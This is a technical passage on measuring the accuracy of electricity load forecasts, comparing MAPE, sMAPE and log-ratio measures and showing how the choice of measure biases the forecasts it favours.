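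Sevlian and Rajagopal (2014), in *A Scaling Law for Short Term Load Forecasting*, tested how far this holds with a year of readings from more than 180,000 customers of Pacific Gas & Electric, a Californian utility. They formed random groups of between one and 100,000 homes, forecast each group's load an hour ahead, and fitted the curve

MAPE = √(β₀/Wᵖ + β₁)

where W is the group's average load in kW. Perfect 1/√W smoothing would mean p = 1 and β₁ = 0. For one of their simpler models, they estimated p = 0.88, √β₀ = 45.4% and √β₁ = 1.52%, which gives these values:

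| Average load | Expected MAPE |
|---|---|
| 1 kW (about one home) | 45% |
| 10 kW | 17% |
| 100 kW | 6.2% |
| 1 MW | 2.7% |
| 10 MW | 1.7% |
| 100 MW | 1.5% |

The smoothing works well up to about 2 MW and then almost stops, because some errors affect every customer at once. If the weather is colder than forecast, thousands of homes use more heating than expected in the same hour, and adding more homes does not cancel the error. For day-ahead forecasts of loads from the same utility, *Distribution System Load and Forecast Model* (2014) puts the floor much higher, at 6.47%.

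*Forecasting Residential Heating and Electricity Demand with Scalable, High-Resolution, Open-Source Models* (2025) isolates the errors that buildings share. When the researchers pooled 2,500 buildings and took each building's reading from a different period, the MAPE for electricity was 2.0%. When they took all the readings from the same hour, it was 28.8%. Pooling 10,000 buildings with staggered hours gave 1.1%, close to half the 2.0% figure, as expected for independent errors with four times as many buildings.

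Small loads are still harder to forecast than large ones, even with newer methods. *FETS Benchmark* (2026), which tests foundation models on many kinds of energy data, places individual homes among the least predictable series and national loads among the most predictable. *Load Forecasting for Households and Energy Communities* (2025) finds that normalised error falls steadily from single households to communities of 100. It also finds that deep learning models beat a simple persistence forecast, which repeats past load, by a wider margin for communities than for single households. An average dominated by single homes is therefore higher, and it may also be worse at distinguishing good models from crude ones.

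The type of load matters as well as its size. *Factors Affecting Load Forecast Accuracy* notes that industrial loads are typically harder to forecast than residential loads of similar size, and mentions industrial zones with MAPEs in double or triple digits. But a high MAPE on a small series is not evidence of a poor model unless we know what a good model could achieve on that series.

### Rating forecasts against unavoidable noise

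In *Scaling-aware rating of count forecasts*, Tichy, Babounikau and colleagues (2022) propose a way to work this out for retail sales. An analyst falls into what they call the "naïve scaling trap" by comparing the errors of slow and fast sellers and mistaking the difference in noise for a difference in forecast quality. To demonstrate the trap, they used sales data from M5, a public forecasting competition, to construct an artificial forecast that was equally good for every product, with only Poisson noise left in the errors. WAPE still made the forecast look worse for a hobby department (77%) than for a food department whose products sold far faster (37%), while MAE made it look worse for the food (0.90 items, against 0.24 for the hobby goods).

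Their method first sorts the forecasts into groups of similar predicted value, for example five groups between 1 and 10 and five more between 10 and 100. The sorting has to use the forecast and not the actual value. Readings that turned out high include many that were high by chance, so even a perfect forecast looks too low on them. (This applies to the feeder results above, where the researchers selected high-demand readings by actual demand, and it probably accounts for some of the extra error at peaks.)

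The next step is to calculate, for each group, the error that a perfect Poisson forecast would have and the errors of several imperfect ones. When a perfect forecast is 10, actual sales have a variance of 10. Tichy and colleagues label a variance of 18 "excellent", 26 "good" and 136 "unacceptable", with further grades in between. To extend these grades to other sales levels, they assume that the variance is μ + f · μ^1.5, where μ is the forecast and f sets the amount of excess noise. Each group is scored from 0% (unacceptable) to 100% (perfect), and the overall rating is the average score, weighted by the number of observations.

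They applied the method to about four weeks of next-day forecasts for the British supermarket chain Sainsbury's, more than 250 million in all. The ratings below use an extension of the absolute error that scores a whole forecast distribution instead of a single number.

| Product group | Sales per item, relative to average | MAE (items) | WAPE | Rating |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fresh | 200% | 1.72 | 37% | 88.7% |
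| Ambient | 75% | 1.01 | 58% | 80.2% |
| Non-food | 29% | 0.50 | 75% | 79.3% |

The WAPE for non-food products is twice that for fresh food, but all three groups count as "excellent" and their ratings differ by less than ten points. A group with a higher WAPE can also get a better rating. With an ordinary machine-learning model on the M5 data, a household department had a WAPE of 66% and a rating of 75.6%, while the food department had a WAPE of 57% and a rating of 64.9%.

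The comparison with a perfect forecast is sound if sales are close to Poisson. The grades are more arbitrary. Tichy and colleagues chose the thresholds so that forecasting the same number for every product would rate "insufficient" under most measures, and they acknowledge that they can't fully explain in theory why the exponent of 1.5 works well. They also worked for Blue Yonder, which supplied the Sainsbury's forecasts and has applied for patents on the method.

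Load forecasters would need a different benchmark, since kilowatt-hours do not follow a Poisson distribution. Sevlian and Rajagopal suggest using their curve as the benchmark. By that standard, an hour-ahead MAPE of 6% is ordinary for a 100 kW feeder but poor for a town that draws 10 MW. They intend the curve only as a rough guide and expect a model built for a particular load to beat it almost every time. Comparisons without such an adjustment are unreliable. Kolassa (2008), in *Can We Obtain Valid Benchmarks from Published Surveys of Forecast Accuracy?*, argues that published accuracy figures are unsuitable targets because companies differ in their products and in how finely they divide their forecasts.

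### When each customer should count equally

A small customer should sometimes count as much as a large one. Blue Yonder wants to retire MAPE, but gives an example in which economists forecast every country's gross domestic product to guide policies that should work equally well in all of them. The first model is off by 3% for the United States and 200% for Tuvalu, and the second by 4% and 10%. The second model's extra error on the United States is about $250 billion, roughly 2,000 times its reduction in error on Tuvalu. It is still the better model for this purpose, and it has the lower MAPE, at 7% compared with 101.5%.

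The example works because the policy affects each country separately, in proportion to its economy, and because both economies are large enough for an error to indicate a fault in the model rather than bad luck. Some load forecasts meet the first condition. For example, a company that sends each household a forecast of its electricity bill has reason to care as much about a 30% error for a small flat as for a large house. The second condition is harder to meet, and Tichy (2023) argues in *Time to Retire the MAPE* that MAPE has become more problematic as companies forecast smaller and smaller quantities.

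Weighting customers equally is wrong when their errors add up to a single cost. A supplier that buys power for the factory and the workshop together has to cover a 51 kW error, and 1 kW of that comes from the workshop.

Even where customers should count equally, MAPE over all readings gives extra weight to each customer's low-demand hours. For a home that draws 0.2 kW at night and 2 kW in the evening, a miss of 0.1 kW counts as 50% at night and 5% in the evening. An analyst can avoid this by dividing each customer's total absolute error by that customer's total demand, then averaging the results over customers. The smallest customers will usually still have the highest percentages, because their loads are the noisiest.

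## How log-ratio measures work

Symmetric MAPE (sMAPE) is an older attempt to make a percentage error treat high and low forecasts alike. It divides each error by the average of the forecast and the actual value:

sMAPE = (1/n) · Σ 200 · |F − A|/(A + F)

Swapping the forecast and the actual value does not change sMAPE. For example, if the two values are 100 and 150 kW, sMAPE is 40% whichever one is the forecast. Log-ratio measures have the same property, and sMAPE is itself a function of the log ratio.

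### The versions of sMAPE

Several formulas go by this name or a similar one. On Hyndsight, Hyndman compares the versions that Armstrong, Flores, Makridakis, and Chen and Yang proposed between 1985 and 2004. All the versions start from the absolute error but multiply and divide it by different quantities.

| Version | Multiplier | Divisor | Range the authors stated | True range |
|---|---|---|---|---|
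| Armstrong (1985) | 200 | A + F | 0 to 200 | No limit in either direction |
| Flores (1986) | 100 | A + F | At most 100 | No limit in either direction |
| Makridakis (1993) | 200 | Absolute value of A + F | | 0 upwards, no maximum |
| Chen and Yang (2004) | 2 | Absolute value of A plus absolute value of F | At most 2 | 0 to 2 |

The true ranges allow for negative loads or forecasts, which can make A + F negative or almost zero. If the load and the forecast are never negative, the versions differ only in scale. This difference can still mislead a reader, because a score of 8% on Flores's scale is 16% on Armstrong's.

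sMAPE became well known through the M3 competition, in which Makridakis and Hibon compared forecasting methods on yearly, quarterly, monthly and other series. The first M-competition had used MAPE as its primary measure, according to *Another look at measures of forecast accuracy*. The University of Nicosia's page *M3 competition* lists sMAPE first among the five measures used in M3. All the M3 data were positive but some of the forecasts were negative, so the choice of formula affected the results, and Hyndman could not reproduce the published scores with any of the definitions. He sees little point in using sMAPE except to compare a new method with the M3 results. Even for that purpose, anyone can download the original forecasts and score them with another measure.

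Kreinovich, Nguyen and Ouncharoen, in *How to Estimate Forecasting Quality*, offer a reason for dividing by the sum. They treat the forecast and the reading as two estimates of an unknown true value v, and look for the smallest ε that puts both of them between (1 − ε)v and (1 + ε)v. If x is the smaller estimate and y the larger, v has to satisfy

y/(1 + ε) ≤ v ≤ x/(1 − ε)

Such a v exists only if ε is at least (y − x)/(x + y), which is sMAPE on Flores's scale, written as a fraction. For values of 100 and 200 kW, the smallest possible ε is 1/3, which gives a v of 150 kW. This derivation treats the forecast and the reading alike. An electricity meter is normally far more accurate than a forecast, so a load forecaster has little reason to place the true value halfway between them.

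Despite the word "symmetric" in its name, sMAPE also penalizes an under-forecast more than an over-forecast of the same size. When the actual load is 100 kW, a forecast of 90 kW scores 10.5% and a forecast of 110 kW scores 9.5%. Goodwin and Lawton raised this objection in *On the asymmetry of the symmetric mean absolute percentage error*.

No sensible measure that depends only on the ratio F/A can be symmetric in both ways. If swapping the forecast and the actual load doesn't change the score, forecasts of 50 kW and 200 kW for a load of 100 kW must score the same, since each is wrong by a factor of two. If equal errors in kilowatts also score the same, so must forecasts of 50 kW and 150 kW. The measure would then rate forecasts of 150 kW and 200 kW as equally good, even though the second error is twice as large.

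### sMAPE as a capped log ratio

To see how sMAPE relates to the log ratio, let L = ln(F/A), so that F = A · exp(L). Substituting this into the formula and cancelling A gives

|F − A|/(A + F) = |exp(L) − 1|/(exp(L) + 1)

Dividing the top and bottom of the right-hand side by exp(L/2) gives

|exp(L/2) − exp(−L/2)|/(exp(L/2) + exp(−L/2))

which is the hyperbolic tangent (tanh) of |L|/2. For a single forecast, therefore,

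sMAPE = 200 · tanh(|ln(F/A)|/2)

The hyperbolic tangent of a small number is almost equal to the number itself, and for large numbers it levels off at 1. sMAPE is therefore very close to the absolute log ratio when errors are small, and it never exceeds 200%.

| Forecast wrong by a factor of | APE if too high | APE if too low | sMAPE | Absolute log ratio (log points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.1 | 10% | 9.1% | 9.5% | 9.5 |
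| 1.5 | 50% | 33% | 40% | 40.5 |
| 2 | 100% | 50% | 66.7% | 69.3 |
| 3 | 200% | 67% | 100% | 109.9 |
| 10 | 900% | 90% | 163.6% | 230.3 |
| 100 | 9,900% | 99% | 196.0% | 460.5 |

*Scoring epidemiological forecasts on transformed scales* (Bosse, Abbott and colleagues, 2023) compared the absolute log ratio with several relative errors and found that sMAPE was the closest to it, even for forecasts wrong by a factor of two or three. For larger errors, sMAPE's cap makes it grow much more slowly than the log ratio. A forecast wrong by a factor of 100 has an sMAPE only a fifth higher than one wrong by a factor of 10, although its log ratio is twice as large.

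The log ratio also explains the different scores for 90 kW and 110 kW. The lower forecast is wrong by a factor of 1.11 and the higher by 1.10, so their log ratios are −10.5 and +9.5 log points. Goodwin and Lawton's objection to sMAPE therefore applies to log measures as well.

### Why use the logarithm?

If the actual load is 100 kW, forecasts of 200 kW and 50 kW have log ratios of +69.3 and −69.3 log points, while their APEs are 100% and 50%. This symmetry alone doesn't justify choosing the logarithm, because sMAPE also gives the two forecasts errors of equal size, as does dividing the error by the larger or the smaller of the forecast and actual values.

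*How Should Relative Changes Be Measured?* (Törnqvist, Vartia and Vartia, 1980) is a working paper that became a journal article in 1985. Törnqvist, Vartia and Vartia consider measures of the relative change from x to y that are zero when x and y are equal, rise continuously with y, and do not depend on the unit. The last condition means the measure can depend only on the ratio y/x, since dividing both values by x is just a change of unit. They write the measure as H(y/x) and define three desirable properties.

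| Property | Condition |
|---|---|
| Symmetric | H(x/y) = −H(y/x) |
| Additive | H(z/x) = H(y/x) + H(z/y) |
| Normed | H(y/x) approaches (y − x)/x for small changes |

If p = y/x and q = z/y, additivity requires H(pq) = H(p) + H(q), and the only continuous functions that satisfy this are multiples of the logarithm, c · ln(p). The third property fixes c at 1, so the natural logarithm of the ratio is the only measure with all three properties. Engineers already use a multiple of it, the decibel, for which c is about 4.34, so doubling a power adds about 3 decibels.

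The signed form of sMAPE is symmetric and normed but not additive. A rise from 100 to 200 kW scores 66.7%, and so does a rise from 200 to 400 kW, but the whole rise from 100 to 400 kW scores 120%, less than the two steps' total of 133.3%. In log points, each step scores 69.3 and the whole rise scores 138.6, which is the sum of the two.

The log ratio is also a relative error, with the logarithmic mean as its divisor. Törnqvist and colleagues write it as (y − x)/L(x, y), where L(x, y) = (y − x)/ln(y/x) for unequal values. The logarithmic mean lies between the geometric mean and the ordinary mean. For 100 and 200 kW, the geometric mean is 141.4 kW, the logarithmic mean is 144.3 kW, and the ordinary mean is 150 kW. An error of 100 kW is 69.3% of the logarithmic mean and 66.7% of the ordinary mean, and the latter percentage is the sMAPE.

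Additivity is useful for tracing where an error came from. Suppose a utility forecasts a load of 150 kW a week ahead, revises the forecast to 120 kW the day before, and then observes 100 kW. The first forecast was 40.5 log points too high, and the revision removed 22.3 of them, leaving 18.2. In percentages, the first forecast was 25% above the revision and the revision was 20% above the actual load, but the first forecast was 50% above the actual load, not 45%. Log errors also add when a forecast multiplies two quantities, such as the number of customers and the average load per customer. If both are 10% too high, the total is 21% too high. In log points, each is 9.53 too high and the total is 19.06 too high.

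These sums work only with signed log ratios. If the revised forecast had been 80 kW, the revision would have been 62.9 log points and the remaining error −22.3. These still add up to 40.5 with their signs, but to 85.2 without them. Accuracy measures drop the signs, so the uniqueness result is a good argument for expressing an individual error as a log ratio but a weaker one for any particular average. The result does not determine whether to average the absolute values, square them or take their median.

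The log ratio has had many names. *On Absolute and Relative Change* (2020) traces it to an 1879 work by McAlister. Törnqvist and colleagues called 100 · ln(y/x) the "log-percentage" and proposed a modified per cent sign for it. Cole (2000) coined "sympercents", also the title of his paper, for symmetric percentage differences. Botchkarev lists the log ratio as the "logarithmic quotient error". *Percentage differences, symmetry, and natural logarithms* (Cole and Altman, 2017) illustrates the symmetry with average heights of 177.3 cm for men and 163.6 cm for women. Men are 8.4% taller than women and women are 7.7% shorter than men, but 100 · ln(y/x) has a magnitude of 8.04 in both directions.

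Cole and Altman write this difference with an ordinary per cent sign. That causes little confusion for heights, but a forecast of 200 kW for an actual load of 100 kW would be "69% too high", which most readers would take to mean a forecast of 169 kW. Giving the difference in log points avoids this confusion.

### Measures built on the log ratio

The simplest log measures replace the error in the MAE and RMSE with the log ratio:

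Mean absolute log error = (100/n) · Σ |ln(F/A)|

Root mean squared log error = 100 · √[(1/n) · Σ (ln(F/A))²]

Both are in log points. To convert a score of m log points into a percentage, take 100 · (exp(m/100) − 1).

Morley, Brito and Welling (2018), in *Measures of Model Performance Based On the Log Accuracy Ratio*, proposed two measures that use medians and include the conversion. They work on space weather, where the number of electrons reaching a satellite can vary by several orders of magnitude, and wanted measures that charge equally for equal factors, read as percentages and resist bad data. Their measure of accuracy is

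Median symmetric accuracy = 100 · (exp(median of |ln(F/A)|) − 1)

For bias, they let M be the median of the signed log ratios and define

Symmetric signed percentage bias = 100 · sign(M) · (exp(|M|) − 1)

The sign is positive if the typical forecast is too high. The table applies these measures to the three feeder readings used earlier, whose log ratios are +22.3, −22.3 and +9.5 log points. The last column shows what happens if somebody mistypes the first forecast as 500 kW instead of 50 kW.

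| Measure | Log points | Converted to per cent | Converted, with the typing error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean absolute log error | 18.1 | 19.8% | 158% |
| Root mean squared log error | 19.0 | 21.0% | 333% |
| Median symmetric accuracy | 22.3 | 25% | 25% |
| Symmetric signed percentage bias | +9.5 | +10% | +10% |

The MAPE of the same forecasts is 18.3%, or 393% with the typing error. Taking logarithms reduces the effect of the error, but only the medians remove it. Their insensitivity to large errors is useful when a meter or database is unreliable, but it is a drawback when the errors are real, because a forecast could fail badly on four evenings out of ten without changing the median much. A measure of the large errors should therefore accompany the median symmetric accuracy of a load forecast.

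A mean absolute log error that converts to 19.8% means that the forecasts were wrong by a typical factor of 1.198, the geometric mean of 1.25, 1.25 and 1.1. A forecast wrong by that factor is either 19.8% too high or 16.5% too low. The conversion always gives the larger figure because it amounts to dividing the error by the smaller of the forecast and the actual value. An under-forecast with an APE of 20%, such as the second reading, therefore becomes 25%.

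Morley and colleagues demonstrate the symmetry with two sets of forecasts for an artificial series, one double the actual values and the other half. Both sets have a median symmetric accuracy of 100% and an sMAPE of 66.7%. The researchers report a MAPE of 50% for the doubled forecasts and 100% for the halved ones, but these figures are swapped, since forecasts of twice the actual value have a MAPE of 100%.

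They also warn against taking logarithms first and then calculating a MAPE, as several studies of the radiation belts have done. A forecast 70% above the actual value then has an error of 4.6% if the actual value is 100,000 and 11.5% if it is 100. The result also depends on the unit. For a load of 1 kW and a forecast of 1.7 kW, the calculation gives 7.7% in watts but fails in kilowatts, because the logarithm of 1 is zero and the calculation divides by it. Subtracting the logarithms without dividing avoids the problem.

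The best-known log measure in energy forecasting is the root mean squared logarithmic error (RMSLE), which is usually calculated from ln(1 + F) − ln(1 + A) so that zero readings are allowed. *The ASHRAE Great Energy Predictor III competition* (2020) describes a contest to predict the meter readings of buildings. The organisers chose RMSLE to reduce the risk that meters with very high consumption would unfairly influence the score. They could not design their own measure because the contest ran as a non-profit competition. *S4ConvD* (Schaller and colleagues, 2025) describes the same scoring in a later study that uses about 20 million rows of the competition's data.

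### Small errors and small customers

For a national load forecast, log measures and MAPE are practically interchangeable. If r is the relative error (F − A)/A, the log ratio is ln(1 + r), which can be expanded as

ln(1 + r) = r − r²/2 + r³/3 − …

When the relative error r is small, the log ratio ln(1 + r) is almost equal to r. A forecast that is 3% too high has a log ratio of +2.96 log points, and one that is 3% too low has a log ratio of −3.05. For errors of 50%, the log ratios are +40.5 and −69.3. A utility with errors of 2% or 3% would learn almost nothing by switching from MAPE to the mean absolute log error.

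The approximation also means that log measures, like percentage errors, give more weight to errors at low demand. In the portfolio of a factory and a workshop, the factory's forecast is 4.9 log points too high and the workshop's is 40.5 too high, so the average is 22.7. The workshop contributes 89% of this average, compared with 91% of the MAPE. Halving the workshop's error would lower the average to 13.6 log points, whereas a perfect forecast for the factory would lower it only to 20.3.

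The logarithmic mean shows why so little changes. It is 1,025 kW for the factory and 2.47 kW for the workshop, so a kilowatt of error counts about 416 times as much at the workshop as at the factory, compared with 500 times under MAPE. If the workshop's forecast were 1 kW too low instead of 1 kW too high, its log ratio would be −69.3 log points and its share of the average would rise to 93%.

Squaring the log ratios increases the imbalance, and the workshop then accounts for almost 99% of the mean squared log error. When organisers choose a squared log measure to stop large meters from dominating, as in the ASHRAE competition, small and erratic meters may dominate instead.

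Bosse and colleagues show that logarithms give large and small loads approximately equal influence if the standard deviation is proportional to the mean. If the variance is proportional to the mean, as with Poisson counts, logarithms give small quantities too much weight, and square roots should be used instead. In forecasts of COVID-19 cases and deaths, they found that scores grew with the predicted number raised to a power between 0.83 and 0.89. Logarithms worked fairly well because this is closer to the power of 1 that suits them than to the 0.5 that suits square roots. Scores for predictions of 10 and 100,000 cases differed by a factor of about 2 on the log scale and more than 10 on the square-root scale.

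Where electricity load falls on this range seems to depend on its size. On the curve that Sevlian and Rajagopal fitted to Californian homes, the MAPE of small groups is roughly proportional to the load to the power −0.44. The error in kilowatts therefore grows with the load to the power 0.56, which is much closer to a square root than to direct proportion. Above a few megawatts the percentage error hardly changes, so logarithms would be the better choice. Neither square roots nor logarithms would equalise the influence of single homes and whole towns in the same portfolio.

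### Forecasts far from the actual value

MAPE and log measures differ most for very bad forecasts. When the actual load is 100 kW, raising the forecast from 200 to 1,000 kW adds 800 percentage points to the APE but only 161 log points to the log ratio. Each extra kilowatt adds less to the log ratio than the one before. An increase from 100 to 200 kW adds 69.3 log points, while an increase from 1,000 to 1,100 kW adds 9.5. This diminishing effect suits quantities that vary by orders of magnitude, but it is hard to justify when every surplus kilowatt costs the same.

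When forecasts are too low, the absolute log ratio grows faster than the APE. If the actual load is 100 kW, lowering the forecast from 10 to 1 kW raises the APE from 90% to 99%, but it raises the absolute log ratio from 230 to 461 log points. As the forecast approaches zero, the APE approaches 100%, while the absolute log ratio grows without limit. The absolute log ratio can therefore be large even when the error has almost no practical importance. If a model forecasts 0.001 kW for a home that draws 0.5 kW, the error is less than half a kilowatt and the APE is 99.8%, but the absolute log ratio is 621 log points. If the other 99 forecasts in a sample of 100 each have an error of 10 log points, this one forecast raises the mean absolute log error from 10 to 16 and the root mean squared log error from 10 to 63.

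Tofallis recommends the log ratio as a replacement for MAPE and finds in simulations that it is far better at selecting the right model. In his simulated data, random factors multiply the true values. Taking logarithms turns these multiplicative errors into additive ones with a constant spread, so the test suits log measures particularly well. A household load that sometimes falls almost to zero would be a harder test.

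### Probabilistic forecasts on a log scale

A probabilistic forecast gives a whole distribution of possible loads instead of one number. A common way to score it is the continuous ranked probability score (CRPS), which extends the absolute error to distributions. If X and X′ are two independent draws from the forecast distribution,

CRPS = E|X − A| − ½ · E|X − X′|

The first term is the average distance between the forecast distribution and the actual value. The second term depends on the spread of the forecast and makes the CRPS a proper score, so forecasters get the best expected score by reporting the distribution they believe in. For a point forecast, the second term is zero and the CRPS is the absolute error. Replacing X, X′ and A with their logarithms turns the CRPS into a probabilistic version of the absolute log ratio.

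This can reverse the ranking of two forecasts. Suppose an electric bus depot draws 40 kW. One forecaster had given equal chances to 1 kW and 35 kW, and another to 15 kW and 20 kW.

| Forecast | CRPS (kW) | CRPS on the log scale (log points) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 or 35 kW | 13.5 | 102 |
| 15 or 20 kW | 21.3 | 77 |

The first forecast is better in kilowatts because 35 kW is close to the actual load, but it is worse on the log scale because 1 kW is wrong by a factor of 40.

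Bosse and colleagues examined forecasts from seven models that predicted COVID-19 cases and deaths in 32 European locations between March 2021 and December 2022. Reversals for individual forecasts were uncommon, but the models' average scores over many dates and places changed considerably. In the original units, the average depended heavily on large countries and on forecasts that kept rising after an epidemic had peaked. On the log scale, failing to predict a rise from a low level mattered more. One model moved up because the log scale penalized its over-forecasts less, but the combined forecast of all the teams stayed in first place. For electricity, an equivalent change would give less weight to large areas and evening peaks and more to small areas and quiet hours.

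Taking logarithms of the forecast and the actual value before calculating the CRPS keeps the score proper. Taking the logarithm of the CRPS itself does not, and in a simulation by Bosse and colleagues, doing so rewarded overconfident models. Dividing by the actual value, as MAPE does, can also make a probabilistic score improper.

Despite its name, the logarithmic score is a different measure. It is the negative logarithm of the probability density that the forecast gave to the actual value A, so lower scores are better. Expressing the load in logarithms multiplies the density at A by A, which adds the same amount to every forecaster's score and leaves the differences between scores unchanged. Du (2020), in *Beyond Strictly Proper Scoring Rules*, proves this for smooth transformations in general and recommends that evaluations of probabilistic forecasts always include the logarithmic score.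 Bosse and colleagues agree that it avoids the choice of scale, but point out that it penalises occasional bad forecasts very severely and is difficult to calculate when forecasters supply only quantiles.

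## Which forecasts log measures favour

The single-number forecast with the best expected score under a log measure is either the geometric mean or the median of the possible loads, depending on the measure. Both are usually higher than the forecast that MAPE favours. When a load is mostly low with occasional high values, as in a household, both are lower than the mean. This matters to a supplier who buys energy for many customers together and therefore needs the mean.

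### The geometric mean and the median

Let x = ln A and c = ln F. The expected squared log ratio is then

E[(c − x)²] = (c − E[x])² + Var(x)

The variance does not depend on the forecast, so the best choice is c = E[ln A]. Converting back from logarithms gives F = exp(E[ln A]), the geometric mean. Tofallis proves that a least-squares regression model fitted to the log ratio also predicts the geometric mean.

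The expected absolute log ratio, E|ln F − ln A|, is lowest when ln F is the median of ln A. Taking logarithms changes the distances between the possible loads but not their order, so the best F is the median of A. Tyralis and Papacharalampous (2025) show in *Variable transformations in consistent loss functions* that the same holds for any increasing transformation.

The two optima can be far apart. For the household with five equally likely evening loads of 0.5, 0.5, 0.5, 2 and 4 kW, the scores in log points are:

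| Forecast | Mean absolute log error | Root mean squared log error |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 kW (median) | 69.3 | 111.8 |
| 1.0 kW (geometric mean) | 83.2 | 87.7 |
| 1.5 kW (mean) | 91.3 | 96.6 |

For a lognormal load, the median and the geometric mean are both exp(μ), so the two measures favour the same forecast. That forecast lies between the MAPE optimum, exp(μ − σ²), and the mean, exp(μ + σ²/2).

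Measures that take the median of the absolute log ratios, such as the median symmetric accuracy, favour the forecast that is, on the log scale, the centre of the shortest interval containing half of the possible loads. For a lognormal load, this is again exp(μ).

RMSLE adds 1 to the forecast and the actual load before taking logarithms, so the forecast that minimises it is exp(E[ln(1 + A)]) − 1, which depends on the unit. For the household, it is 1.19 kW if the data are in kilowatts and 1.00 kW if they are in watts.

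Tyralis and Papacharalampous derive these results from a general rule. If a measure squares the difference between g(F) and g(A), its optimal forecast is g⁻¹(E[g(A)]), the mean of the transformed values converted back to the original units. If g is the square root and the load is lognormal, the optimal forecast is exp(μ + σ²/4), which is halfway between the geometric mean and the mean on a log scale.

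They also tested the rule on 8,798 house sales in Melbourne, using half of them to fit three models that predict price from building area. The first model minimised the squared error of the prices' square roots, the second the squared error of the prices, and the third the squared error of the squared prices. Predictions rose from the first model to the third. On the other half of the sales, each model scored best on the measure used to fit it.

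### Tofallis's simulations

Tofallis based his case for log measures partly on a contest between five models. The true model predicts 10, and its rivals predict 8, 9, 11 and 12. In each run he multiplied the true value by random noise and checked which model had the best score. At a noise level of 0.3, the results were:

| Measure | Runs in which the true model scored best |
|---|---|
| MAPE | 27% |
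| sMAPE | 54% |
| Squared log ratio | 62% |

A model that forecast too low had the lowest MAPE in 69% of the runs, while one of the two models that forecast too high had the lowest in only 4%.

The expected scores explain the pattern. If the logarithm of the noise is normal with mean zero and standard deviation 0.3, they are:

| Model's prediction | 8 | 9 | 10 | 11 | 12 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
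| Expected MAPE | 25.6% | 23.6% | 24.7% | 28.4% | 34.2% |
| Root mean squared log error (log points) | 37.4 | 31.8 | 30.0 | 31.5 | 35.1 |

The model that predicts 9 has a lower expected MAPE than the true model, which predicts 10, so MAPE would favour the wrong model more often in longer samples. The squared log ratio favours the model whose prediction is closest, in logarithms, to the geometric mean of the sample. In a short sample, that mean may be nearer to 9 or 11 than to 10, so the squared log ratio could also favour the wrong model, but these mistakes would disappear with more data.

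sMAPE has no downward bias here either. It rises with the absolute log ratio, and the noise is symmetric in logarithms, so its optimum is also 10. It probably does worse than the squared log ratio because it behaves more like a median, and the median of a normal sample varies about 25% more than the mean from one sample to the next.

The contest shows convincingly that MAPE is biased, but its noise favours log measures, partly because it is multiplicative. Tofallis also centred the noise so that the "true" value of 10 is the geometric mean of the outcomes, which is the forecast that the squared log ratio favours. With lognormal noise, the average outcome is 10.46, almost midway between the models that forecast 10 and 11. Ordinary squared error would therefore choose 11 almost as often as 10, and would look inaccurate even though it correctly targets the mean. If the noise factor had averaged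 1 instead, the mean outcome would be 10 but the geometric mean would be 9.56, and the squared log ratio would choose 9 almost as often as 10.

Tofallis also ran simulations with additive noise, and the log measure again favoured models that forecast too low. At the highest noise level, the model it selected was too low in 34% of runs and too high in 15%. Symmetric additive noise around a value of 10 leaves both the mean and the median at 10 but lowers the geometric mean, for example to about 9.5 if the noise has a standard deviation of 3. The absolute log ratio would avoid this bias, since its optimum is the median.

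Tofallis fitted lines to real data from 81 software projects. The line that minimised MAPE under-predicted 61 of them (75%), while the line fitted to the log ratio under-predicted 49 (60%). The log line is better balanced, though still too low more often than not. But counting under-predictions shows whether a line runs through the median, not whether its predictions add up to the right total. With a lognormal load and a σ of 0.7, a forecaster who correctly gives the mean is too high 64% of the time, so the only forecast with an unbiased total would look biased upwards by this count.

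Log measures therefore remove the downward bias if the forecaster wants a typical value, but only reduce it if the forecaster wants the mean.

### The shortfall in totals

Suppose a supplier serves 1,000 similar households. Each household's demand in a given hour is lognormal with a median of 1 kW and a σ of 0.7, which gives a mean of 1.28 kW. The supplier forecasts each one separately and adds up the results.

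| Forecast for each household | Value | Sum over 1,000 households | Shortfall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | 1.28 kW | 1,278 kW | None |
| Optimum under either log measure | 1.00 kW | 1,000 kW | 22% |
| Optimum under MAPE | 0.61 kW | 613 kW | 52% |

The shortfall does not even out over many customers, because every forecast is biased in the same direction and the biases add up. If the households vary independently, the random errors largely cancel. The total load then has a standard deviation of only 32 kW, so it will almost always be between 1,200 and 1,350 kW. A supplier who bought 1,000 kW would have to find more than 200 kW at short notice in practically every such hour.

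The relative shortfall is 1 − exp(−σ²/2) under the log measures and 1 − exp(−1.5σ²) under MAPE. For a national load with a σ of 0.03, the shortfall under the log measures is less than 0.05%, so the problem concerns forecasts for homes, small businesses and perhaps small feeders.

A σ of 0.7 appears realistic for a home. Kuusela, Norros and colleagues (2018), in *Hierarchical multiplicative model for characterizing residential electricity consumption*, studied a year of half-hourly readings from 995 Irish homes. They adjusted each reading for the week's total consumption and the home's usual weekly pattern. The remaining variation was close to lognormal for most homes, and the variance of its logarithm averaged 0.635, which corresponds to a σ of about 0.8. At that σ, the shortfall is 27% under the log measures and 61% under MAPE.

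The correlation between successive half-hours in the Irish data was about 0.53 on the log scale, so a forecaster who also knew the previous reading could lower σ to about 0.67. But nobody knows the week's total in advance. A σ of 0.7 therefore seems reasonable for half-hourly forecasts of a single home, and slightly low for forecasts made a day ahead.

It is less certain that loads follow a lognormal distribution. *Eliciting Private User Information for Residential Demand Response* (2017) fits lognormal distributions to the consumption of 1,000 Californian customers between 5 and 6 pm. But *Measuring privacy in smart metering anonymized data* (2020) finds that meter readings generally follow an exponential distribution, which has far more values close to zero than a lognormal one.

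With an exponential load, the two log measures favour different forecasts. Absolute log ratios favour the median, which is 31% below the mean, while squared log ratios favour the geometric mean, which is 44% below it. MAPE has no optimum, as in Gneiting's asset simulation. The 22% figure is therefore only an example, but the total falls short under either distribution.

### Why only means add up

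Planners often want coherent forecasts, meaning that the forecasts for the parts add up to the forecast for the whole. In the commentary *Do we want coherent hierarchical forecasts, or minimal MAPEs or MAEs?* (2022), Kolassa argues that this requirement conflicts with most error measures. The mean of a sum equals the sum of the means, even when the parts are correlated. Medians, geometric means and (−1)-medians do not generally have this property.

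His example has two independent series with the same gamma distribution, which is skewed, takes only positive values and has a mean of 2. The table adds the squared log ratio to his results.

| Measure | Best forecast for each series | Sum of the two | Best forecast for the total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Squared error | 2 | 4 | 4 |
| Absolute error or absolute log ratio | 1.678 | 3.356 | 3.672 |
| Squared log ratio | 1.526 | 3.052 | 3.512 |
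| MAPE | 0.693 | 1.386 | 2.674 |

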